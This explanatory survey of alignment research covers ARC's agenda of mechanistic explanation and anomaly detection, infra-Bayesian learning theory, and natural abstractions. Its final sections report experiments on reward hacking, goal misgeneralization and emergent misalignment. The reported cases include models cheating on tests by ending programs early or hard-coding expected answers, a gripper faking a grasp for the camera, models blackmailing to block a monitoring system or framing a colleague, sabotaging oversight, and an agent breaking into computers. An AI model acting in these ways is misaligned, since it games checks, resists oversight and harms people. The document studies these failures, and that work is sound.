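$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

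Suppose a model causes harm only when three of its components fire together, and each fires with probability $10^{-6}$. If they fire independently, multiplying gives a probability of $10^{-18}$, and sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs to find a case. But multiplying is only safe if the independence follows from the network's structure. If one hidden cause makes all three fire together, the true probability is $10^{-6}$, a trillion times higher. ARC therefore wants to break a network into pieces that are individually harmless and can't combine to cause harm.

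A very low failure rate gives some protection against distribution shift. If no input becomes more than $k$ times as likely under the new conditions, then

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{new}}(\text{failure}) \le k\,\Pr\nolimits_{\text{old}}(\text{failure}).$$

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate under those conditions is 0.03%. Suppose the conditions then change, and any input can become up to $k = 10{,}000$ times more likely. The limit on the new failure rate is $k$ times the old limit, which is 3, and this is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. If a mechanistic estimate correctly put the old rate at $10^{-12}$, the new rate would be at most $10^{-8}$. The bound doesn't cover inputs that were impossible under the old conditions, so the developers still have to choose a wide enough range of inputs at the start.

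They also need a detector that can distinguish even a perfect fake from the real thing. This is the original ELK problem, which ARC hopes to solve with mechanistic anomaly detection.

### What ARC has yet to solve

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because their high-order cumulants are small, but training can make them large. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had partial results for a network with two layers of weights, one random and one trained, if the hidden layer was very wide. More generally, ARC says it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of structure, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

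It isn't clear what form an explanation should take. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, has a very short description: the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed. But using this description to find out what the network does would require repeating the training. ARC's best guess is that an explanation should be a series of descriptions, each longer than the one before but quicker to run.

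Some networks may be impossible to explain from their weights alone. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the code reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. If training could produce a network like this, studying the finished weights would not explain it, so ARC wants to record the network's structure as it forms during training. However, a company might keep adapting an old base model whose training nobody monitored. The former ARC researcher thought this could make the plan unworkable unless the company trained a new model from scratch.

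Developers also cannot learn from a model's weights what inputs it will receive, such as how often people will ask a chatbot for help with homework. ARC argues that samples are acceptable here because training may have shaped the model to fool people, but nothing has shaped the world's data for that purpose. If a quantity follows a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown mean, developers can estimate the mean from samples and then calculate how often the quantity will be extreme. For values more than two standard deviations above the true mean, this method has about an eighth of the squared error of counting such values in the samples. But nobody has a comparable description of the questions people will put to a future model.

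The plan also needs a mathematical function that scores outcomes, to serve as the target for aligning the model. The Alignment Research Center calls this perhaps the most neglected part of the agenda. One idea is an AI that keeps its user safe, helps the user learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's later judgement. Developers would then have to stop the AI from raising its score by influencing that judgement.

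Work on mechanistic anomaly detection is the least advanced. Nobody has turned the problem into a well-defined conjecture, and the work was mostly on hold in mid-2026. Part of the difficulty is deciding which differences from training matter. If the vault gets a new type of lock, the diamond will be safe for a reason that never occurred in training, and a detector that flags every new reason would be useless.

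### A former researcher's objections

The former ARC researcher worked there from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed in the plan. In a critique published in 2025, he worried most about facts that nothing inside a network explains. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because a man of that name won an election, and nobody could derive the name or the election from the weights. An explanation of the model's behaviour must assume such facts. But if it may assume anything, it could assume that "the model behaves well when people ask it to", which would make it useless for alignment. He knew of no way to decide which facts an explanation should be allowed to assume.

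He also doubted that a search for explanations would focus on the right things. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both. A search that rewards good explanations could use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory before it found anything about deception.

Explanations that mention goals posed a third problem. People can explain the food in a shop by saying that competent staff have the job of stocking the shelves. Similarly, the diamond might appear on screen because a competent AI wants it to appear there. That explanation applies equally to an AI that honestly guards the diamond and one that fakes the image, so an anomaly detector that relied on it would miss the fake.

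One ARC researcher replied that the difficulties seemed no worse than those of explaining networks in the first place, and would be easier to address once ARC had a working notion of explanation. After further discussion, he conceded that no realistic use of the method could avoid the problem of brute facts.

Christiano gave a bolder answer in 2026. ARC had been willing to accept some facts about computations without explanation, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. It now intends to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, including how much losing its queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning. The method can take only facts about outside data as given, and it should prefer simple ones. For example, the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of the network, but the claim that the model always behaves well is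 about as complicated as the model itself, so the method should reject it.

He thinks the budget problem largely disappears too. An explanation would describe the structure that training put into the model, and the estimator would handle the endless unstructured details as it spent more time on a question. He agrees with the objection about goals in one important case, where an aligned AI builds another AI, because ARC's method doesn't guarantee that the new one will be aligned.

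This answers the question of where to draw the line, and it makes the plan easier to test, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure to explain a chess program by calling something a brute fact. It also makes the plan more ambitious than the one the critic had doubted, and it relies on a measure of complexity that ARC doesn't yet have. "The model always behaves well" is a short sentence in English, but whether it counts as complicated depends on the language ARC writes its explanations in.

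### Christiano's bets

In August 2026, on taking charge of ARC again, Christiano described the programme as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he considered very likely. The second is that finding an explanation for what a network does isn't much harder than training the network, and he gave this a less than even chance. Mathematicians have usually managed to explain the patterns they discovered by hand, and he hopes a computer search can likewise explain what a computer search has found.

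He presented ARC's work as a backup. He guessed there was a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Even then, those methods might provide months or years, and people would need a way to use that time. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, extend them to real data, and answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. The former researcher put the chance at practically zero, and recalled that his colleagues usually said 10–20%.

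Christiano estimated that ARC's work over the next few years would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent of its current level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He considered this exceptional for one small organisation. He also thought that if the bets were going to fail, ARC had a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

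## Learning theory and natural abstractions

ARC wants an explanation of each particular network. Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, who run separate theory-first programmes, look for facts that would hold for any capable learner. Kosoy wants to prove that a learner will do well in a world it can't fully describe, and to use the same theory to define what a person wants. Wentworth asks when two learners that represent the world differently must still share a concept such as "diamond".

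### Worlds too large to describe

Kosoy leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) describes her attempt to repair AIXI and turn it into a general theory of intelligent agents. She compares the goal to cryptography, where a provably secure protocol still doesn't protect someone who uses a birthday as a password. A proof that a design is aligned wouldn't bring certainty either, but it would let people concentrate on checking the proof's assumptions. She thinks that experiments without a theory give little confidence that their results will hold at new scales or for new algorithms.

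Learning theorists usually judge a learner by its regret, which is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the learner earned. If regret grows like $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, it is about 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average regret per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

Most guarantees of this kind assume realisability, meaning that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) introduces infra-Bayesianism as a way to do without this assumption. Realisability fails for AIXI in any world that contains AIXI, and it can also fail when ordinary learners meet. If Alice and Bob each expect the other to use a strategy from a certain list, the best way to learn against everything on the list may not be on it. At least one of them then faces an opponent that none of their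 hypotheses describes. Reflective oracles avoid this problem, but Kosoy objects that every agent has to use the same oracle, as if someone had designed them all together.

Pathak, a colleague of Kosoy's at CORAL, has asked how serious the problem is. A learner can't simulate something more complex than itself, but it isn't clear when learning requires an exact simulation.

### Choosing the best worst case

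A Bayesian has to give every possibility a probability, even when there is no basis for choosing one. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, allows an agent to hold a whole set $\Psi$ of probability distributions and pick the policy with the best worst case:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\mu\in\Psi}\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[\text{reward}\mid\pi].$$

Suppose a risky act yields a reward of 10 in one environment and 0 in another, while a safe act yields 4 in both. A Bayesian who considers the environments equally likely expects 5 from the risky act and takes it. An agent whose set includes both environments compares the worst cases, 0 and 4, and takes the safe act. The set can also express partial knowledge. If it includes only distributions that give the first environment a 45% to 60% chance, the risky act has an expected reward of at least 4.5, and the agent takes it.

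An agent that chooses by worst case must be careful when it learns that something didn't happen. For example, an urn might hold 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Bet A pays \$1 if a ball drawn from the urn is red or yellow, and bet B pays \$1 if it is black or yellow. A's worst case is a one-third chance of winning, while B always has a two-thirds chance, so the agent plans to take B. It then learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it updates each distribution separately, B's worst case falls to 0 (there may be no black balls) and A's is still one third, so the agent switches to A.

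The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping the payoff each distribution expected from the branch that didn't happen. Each member of the set becomes a scaled distribution plus an offset, and the value of a payoff $f$ becomes $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b$, where $b$ is the expected winnings from yellow. The worst cases are still one third and two thirds, so the agent stays with B. Wei Dai's updateless agent keeps its card hidden for a similar reason.

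*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working infra-Bayesian agent. In the main test, the agent repeatedly chose between two options, one giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the second option also occasionally gave a penalty of 1,000. The agent did not assign any probability to being in a risky world.

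| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who assumes 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who assumes 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who assumes 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent outperformed only the Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, and in mostly safe worlds its caution greatly reduced its performance. That loss may be worth accepting when the catastrophe is irreversible. But somebody still has to decide which dangers to include in the set, and an agent that guarded against every conceivable danger might find no policy worth choosing.

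Aryal and colleagues also gave their agent a version of Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts \$10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind another, visible \$1. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, taking only the closed box is worth $10\alpha$ and taking everything is worth $10(1-\alpha)+1$. Leaving the dollar is therefore better when $\alpha > 0.55$, and the agent behaved accordingly. The programmers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

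### What the regret bounds promise

Worst-case reasoning becomes less pessimistic once the agent can learn what the worst case is. In Kosoy's theory, each hypothesis is a partial description of the world. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) gives the example of a car. Physics limits how fast it can accelerate, and a learner can discover those limits without predicting whether the driver will press the pedal.

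The basic setting is a robust bandit. In each round the learner picks an action $x$, an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis $h^*$ allows for that action, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. With $r$ as the reward, regret is

$$R_T = T\,\max_x \min_{P\in h^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_P[r] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\Big].$$

The learner is therefore compared with someone who knows $h^*$ but not what the adversary will do. Suppose that locking the vault's inner door stops at least 90 thieves in 100, whatever they try, and that no other action guarantees as much. A learner with low regret will eventually stop at least about 90 in 100, even though it has no model of thieves.

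In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) found conditions that determine when learning of this kind is possible. For a task of repeated episodes with a limited number of states and actions, they improved the growth of regret from $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt T$. Ignoring other factors, regret after a million episodes would be 1,000 instead of 10,000.

Their general estimation method is a market, like the one in logical induction. Every hypothesis has a bettor that profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions conflict with it. Another bettor, a pessimist, profits when the predicted reward is higher than the actual reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can then profit forever, so the total error stays small. The method isn't computationally efficient.

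In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak's *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for a class of these problems. Its regret grows like $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. No learner can do better than $\sqrt T$ on the whole class, because the class includes a familiar problem with that lower bound.

A simpler version of their learner, with regret of about $T^{2/3}$, shows how this works. It keeps an ellipsoid of the combinations of action and average outcome it treats as possible. For a block of rounds, it plays the action with the best worst case inside the ellipsoid, then averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside, it enlarges the ellipsoid. The ellipsoid starts out too small, so the learner at first underestimates how bad the worst case can be. If the adversary never uses some of its freedom, the learner may never discover that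 freedom, but it doesn't need to in order to keep its regret low.

The assumptions are strong. Actions and outcomes lie in balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations for the average outcome (with a further condition that stops the solutions from only just touching the ball). Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so no fast method exists for them unless P = NP. This is worrying for a programme that aims to describe real-world agents, although a different class of hypotheses might avoid the problem.

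In Kosoy's work on the car problem, each prediction is a set of possible outcomes. It counts as correct if it includes what happens and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. She proved that for any class of hypotheses, the smallest achievable number of mistakes over $N$ rounds either stays bounded, grows roughly like $\sqrt N$, or grows in proportion to $N$, in which case the learner never really learns.

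All these results still need a true hypothesis on the list. That hypothesis can be vague, which makes the assumption much easier to satisfy, but a list of partial descriptions can still contain no true one. The regret bounds also rely on repeated rounds in which the learner can recover from mistakes. Suppose that in one world action A brings permanent ruin and B permanent success, and in another the reverse holds. No learner can do well in both. Kosoy calls such irreversible steps traps, and they matter for alignment because the most serious mistakes there cannot be undone. She suggests, among other things, starting with actions known to be safe and using them to discover more. She concedes that with a rich set of hypotheses, such discoveries can be approximate at best.

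### Working out what the user wants

Kosoy's own alignment proposal, Physicalist Superimitation, describes an AI that infers its user's goals and pursues them better than the user could. It is still informal. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would:

1. work out which computations the universe is running;
2. find the agents among them;
3. identify the user, and discard the hypothesis if it contains no user or more than one;
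4. infer the user's utility function, which scores outcomes.

It would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility, using each hypothesis's own version of the user.

The AI starts in a room with the user, who sees everything it outputs while it watches them. This lets it identify the user as the agent with which it has the shortest loop of cause and effect at the beginning. The AI infers the goal only from the user as they were before it began to influence them, so it gains nothing by changing them.

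Any behaviour perfectly fits the goal "do exactly what this person does", so fit alone can't identify a person's goal. Kosoy therefore penalises contrived goals. Roughly, a goal's score is the amount of information needed to write a program that serves it as well as the person does, minus the information needed to state the goal. If the program takes 300 bits and the goal takes 50, the score is 250. Stating "do exactly what this person does" requires a complete description of the person's behaviour, so that goal scores about zero. The AI also uses this score to determine which computations are agents.

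Kosoy has been frank about the gaps in her framework. She conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour determines its goal almost uniquely, but this turned out to be false as stated, though other versions may be true. Her theory of which computations the universe runs couldn't represent a wish that some computation *not* run, so the AI would ignore, for example, a user's wish that nobody simulate a person in pain. Kosoy called this by far the biggest problem with the framework and later proposed a solution.

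Another, more basic tension is that the AI can presumably infer a goal exactly only from someone who already pursues it perfectly, and such a person doesn't need the AI. With anyone else, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of the AI pursuing it better than the person does. Kosoy hopes greater computing power will give the AI an advantage, but has no proof that this advantage outweighs the errors.

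Many people object that humans don't have utility functions. Kosoy answers that calling an AI "aligned" already assumes a model in which people have fairly definite values. The sun's centre of mass isn't perfectly well defined either, since nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun, yet astronomers use it without trouble. This is a fair defence of the model, but astronomers know that their error is tiny, whereas nobody knows how far a powerful AI would go wrong by treating a person's muddled wishes as a single consistent goal.

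Unlike MIRI's researchers, Kosoy is pessimistic about building AI around corrigibility, which she doesn't consider a very natural concept. She hopes instead to prove that the AI optimises the user's goals according to the user's own beliefs. She suspects that deep learning may already be close to the kind of general learner her theory needs, but studying it is a low priority for her, partly because a breakthrough could also make AI more capable.

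### When two minds must share a concept

Wentworth's programme is another approach to ontology identification. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* defines his natural abstraction hypothesis in two parts. The first is that most systems affect distant things only through a small summary of their details, and that these summaries are the concepts people use. For example, a gas has an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room needs to know little more than its temperature. The second is that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same concepts.

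*Natural Latents: The Concepts* illustrates the mathematics with two drawings. Alice draws random green and purple lines. Bob receives a copy with only the green lines and adds purple ones of his own. Anybody who wants to predict Bob's picture from Alice's needs to remember only the green lines. Those lines are a natural latent of the two pictures. ("Latent" means that a model uses the variable to explain what it observes.)

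For two observable parts of the world $X_1$ and $X_2$, a latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

$$\text{mediation:}\quad P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda),$$

$$\text{redundancy:}\quad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)\ \text{ for some functions } f_1, f_2.$$

Mediation means that once $\Lambda$ is known, neither part gives any further information about the other. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$.

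In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved a theorem about translating between two agents' latents. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural.

The proof starts by fixing the value of Bob's latent. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are then independent, but Alice's latent can still be computed from either one. Two independent quantities that always agree must be constant, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. Conversely, if every latent that satisfies mediation determines Alice's, then $X_1$ and $X_2$ must each determine it, since Bob could use either as his latent. Alice's latent is therefore a function of each one alone, which is the redundancy condition.

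The theorem's tolerance for errors matters because natural latents are rarely exact. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always agree, unless the coin is close to fair. Given one batch, the average uncertainty about the other's result is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines Carol's result to within about 0.12 bits.

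Some pairs of observables have no useful natural latent. If two witnesses answer yes or no and agree only 90% of the time, no fact about their answers can be determined with certainty from either one alone. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist, and the theorem applies only when they do.

### Finding the diamond

If we examine two small pieces of the stone in the vault, the crystal structure of either one shows that the stone is diamond and not glass. Once that structure is known, the exact vibrations in one piece give almost no information about those in the other. "This is diamond" is therefore roughly a natural latent of the two pieces. An AI that makes the same predictions about the pieces as we do, and has variables that explain why they are alike, must have the information that the stone is diamond. This holds whether the AI models the stone in terms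 of atoms, nuclei or something physicists haven't thought of. That is much better than the tool in Soares's example, which stopped working when the system discovered nuclear physics.

But the theorem only establishes that a translation exists. "A diamond is on the screen" can be a natural latent of two successive frames of the video, and developers would still have to find out which of the AI's variables concerns the diamond itself and which concerns the screen. The same distinction separates ELK's direct translator from its human simulator. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that matching words to latents is still hard. A network trained to predict video may also make no predictions about physical diamonds, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

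The tolerance for error is also a problem because the theorem uses average uncertainty. Suppose the picture is fake in one case in a million and correct otherwise. Someone who sees only the picture is then uncertain about the diamond by about 0.00002 bits on average, far less than in Carol's example. By that measure the picture is an excellent guide to the diamond, even though it is wrong in every case the developers care about. To rule this out, the developers would need predictions about situations in which fakes are common, or other observations that a thief can't fake.

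### Do trained networks share concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell offer several reasons to expect shared concepts. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the concept. Researchers find recognisable human concepts inside neural networks, and can sometimes merge parts of different networks successfully. A learner with limited memory also has a reason to keep only the natural latent, since it is the smallest summary that connects two parts of the world. This last argument is an intuition about learning that the theorem doesn't prove.

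In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models by checking which captions or pictures each treated as most similar. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely, which supports the hypothesis. But the highest score was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding concepts inside a network, give less reassuring results. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained them on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random starting point. Each had about 131,000 features, but only 30% were shared. The tool may be at fault, since the network was the same every time. Even so, a recognisable feature is weak evidence that every method, let alone every mind, would find the same concept.

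Sceptics add that current models learn from human photographs, text and code, so their agreement may reflect a shared picture of the human-scale world. A learner with different instruments, or working at another scale, might settle on other concepts. AlphaZero offers a test because it learned chess without any human games. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that they could read many human chess concepts from its network. Lisa Schut and colleagues later extracted ideas that seemed new to human players, and four grandmasters got better at the relevant positions after studying examples. This suggests a system can go beyond human concepts without becoming impossible to understand. But chess is a small domain with exact rules, and the grandmasters studied examples chosen to be teachable.

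*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) formalised proofs of several of Wentworth's earlier results, but criticised the programme's progress, research methods and relevance to alignment. The 2025 theorem addresses part of the criticism about progress, since it states its conditions exactly and allows for errors, but it comes with no test on a trained network.

Another objection is that a realistic model of the world would contain endlessly many latents at every scale, most of them as unimportant as an obscure species of microbe. A theory that treats them all alike wouldn't identify the ones that matter. The programme's usual answer is that some latents are natural over much larger parts of the world than others, so they can be ranked. This ranking would favour temperature over the details of one microbe, but it is less clear that it would favour the things people care about,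 which may occupy very little of the world. Wentworth and Lorell's examples of natural latents are the temperature of a gas, the bias of a die, and the slowly changing part of a random process.

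## What experiments show about misspecified goals

Christiano also helped start empirical safety research by co-writing two papers, in 2016 and 2017, that shaped the field. Experiments since then have tested several of the theorists' predictions.

### The cleaning robot

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wanted to discuss accidents in machine learning without relying on stories about superintelligence. They imagined a robot that cleans an office, and described five ways its developers could get it wrong:

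| What the developers got wrong | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The objective | Side effects | Knock over a vase because that makes cleaning faster |
| The objective | Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess |
| How often they can check the result | Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because it can't ask about every object |
| The learning process | Unsafe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
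| The learning process | Distribution shift | Use its office habits on a factory floor |

The vault system that fakes the camera's picture is a case of reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues thought developers of simple systems could often correct such problems as they arose, but expected more trouble from agents that act over longer periods. They also saw flaws in some of their own remedies. Capping the reward won't stop the robot from closing its eyes, because doing so already earns the ordinary score for a clean office. Developers could plant a tempting weakness as a trip wire and stop any agent that exploited it, but a capable agent might recognise the trap and exploit a less obvious weakness instead.

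### A reward learned from people

For costly oversight, Amodei and colleagues suggested training a model to predict the reward, so that it could score the cases people have no time to check. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this work with modern neural networks. Three processes run at once:

1. The agent acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more of the *predicted* reward.
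2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better.
3. Training adjusts the reward predictor to agree with the person's choices so far.

If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the predictor's probability that the person prefers the first is

$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

With totals of 3 and 1, this is about 88%. If the person then picks the second clip, training narrows the gap. (The full method also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time.)

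With 700 human comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks without seeing the true score. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents learned a good deal in most of them but never got past the first level of Q*bert. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), writing a reward for the backflip by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip.

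When Christiano and colleagues collected all their human comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, so the rallies never ended. As the agent improved, it reached situations that the early comparisons didn't cover. Learning itself caused the distribution shift in this case, and the researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback throughout training.

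The other failure was a small-scale example of the vault problem, which was first described four years later. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its gripper between the camera and the object. This made it look as if it was holding the object, so people rewarded it. The developers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the picture to help people judge depth.

This is the basic loop of empirical safety research: learn a reward from human judgements, train on it, search for failures, correct the judgements or the data, and train again. It worked on the gripper because somebody noticed that the hand was empty, and developers later used the same method on chatbots.

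### The coin at the end of the level

People can also judge every training example correctly and still get an agent with the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. Its best-known agent was trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it.

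The score alone can make such a failure look like partial success. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of new levels, but a baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues then trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and tested it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The rewards had never favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network, the images or the training procedure. In another maze, an agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need before opening the remaining chests,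 because keys had become part of what it pursued and were no longer only a means to the reward.

More varied training helps a great deal. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and Shah and colleagues found that varying its position over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But a maze agent trained to find cheese kept heading for the usual corner until the researchers varied the cheese's position over quite a large area. Nobody had a rule for predicting how much variety each task would need. The researchers also knew in advance that position was the misleading clue, because they had designed the training levels that way.

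The word "goal" is imprecise even for agents this simple. Each of these networks has one part that chooses actions and another that predicts future reward. In CoinRun, the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

### Bad advice and bad characters

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o (briefly trained it further) on examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect called emergent misalignment.

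In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced this effect and also found it with wrong advice in eight other subjects, using 6,000 examples in each. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct answers in the same subjects showed no such change. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice.

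The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. A reward contains much less information than a written example of bad advice, so the result suggests that the model already had something like a malicious character, which training only had to strengthen. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that fits this explanation. It is strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned versions made them behave better. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, identified another pattern that is associated with the model's usual role as an assistant and that training on bad advice weakens. Strengthening this pattern reduced the misalignment score to below 1%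 in every misaligned model the researchers tested.

Two papers from 2026 confirm that the effect is large. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, models fine-tuned on narrow medical, finance and sports data gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of unrelated prompts. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* reports misalignment rates above 40% for OLMo 3 7B, a small open model that gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. The rates were generally highest for questions about safety and harm.

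Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to train a model on risky financial advice without making it more broadly misaligned. In most cases misalignment grew as the training loss fell, and no schedule of training steps gave clearly better behaviour at the same loss. They also fine-tuned models on chemistry answers people had written for a public website. The most unpopular answers caused more misalignment than the most popular ones, but even the popular ones caused some. Bad content may therefore not be the whole explanation, and fine-tuning could also be wearing away a model's earlier safety training.

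They found that a simple formula, applied to a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning, could explain between 20% and 50% of the variation in how well the model would behave on different questions afterwards. This should interest theorists because it partly predicts generalisation, although it is a statistical regularity and not the kind of explanation ARC wants.

### When a model learns to cheat

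Developers sometimes accidentally reward models for cheating. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned in other ways. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced this with an openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B. They replaced the tests for 103 programming problems with incorrect ones, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by copying the expected answers into its code, and its instructions hinted at these tricks. After 24 training steps, in the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so nearly every time.

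Jose and Stastny then put the models in situations unrelated to programming. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a monitoring system. In another, it could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to.

Critics say such experiments mostly test whether a model can reason its way through a contrived story. This is a fair objection to treating a single case of blackmail as evidence of a hidden goal, but it is less of a problem here because the cheating and non-cheating models faced the same stories and behaved differently.

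The most successful remedy was inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this exercise. The model still learns to cheat, but in Jose and Stastny's experiment it became hardly more misaligned than models that never cheated, probably because cheating with permission doesn't suggest a bad character. The remedy may not be reliable, though, since another replication in 2026, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit.

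Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this belief before it learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model's statements suggested that this had worked, as it defended the belief in debates and approved of its own cheating. But the documents made the outcome worse. After learning to cheat, the model scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, depending on the run, while models not trained on the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

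Learning to cheat doesn't always lead to such wide misbehaviour. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. Other models exploit badly chosen scores without being trained to cheat. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gave leading models text versions of small safety puzzles, each with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. In several puzzles, the models earned high rewards while failing the hidden objective. Reinforcement learning didn't correct this in models of up to 14 billion weights, because they settled on a rewarding strategy before they tried the safe one. In a puzzle about accepting interruption, some models appeared to behave safely only because they misunderstood the situation. During 2026, agents in tests and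 in ordinary use also pursued scores in unintended ways, in one case by breaking into another organisation's computers.

### Repairs that pass the test

Emergent misalignment looked easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, and that remainder came from one ambiguous answer. Training on the same number of examples of good health advice lowered the score to 0.5%.

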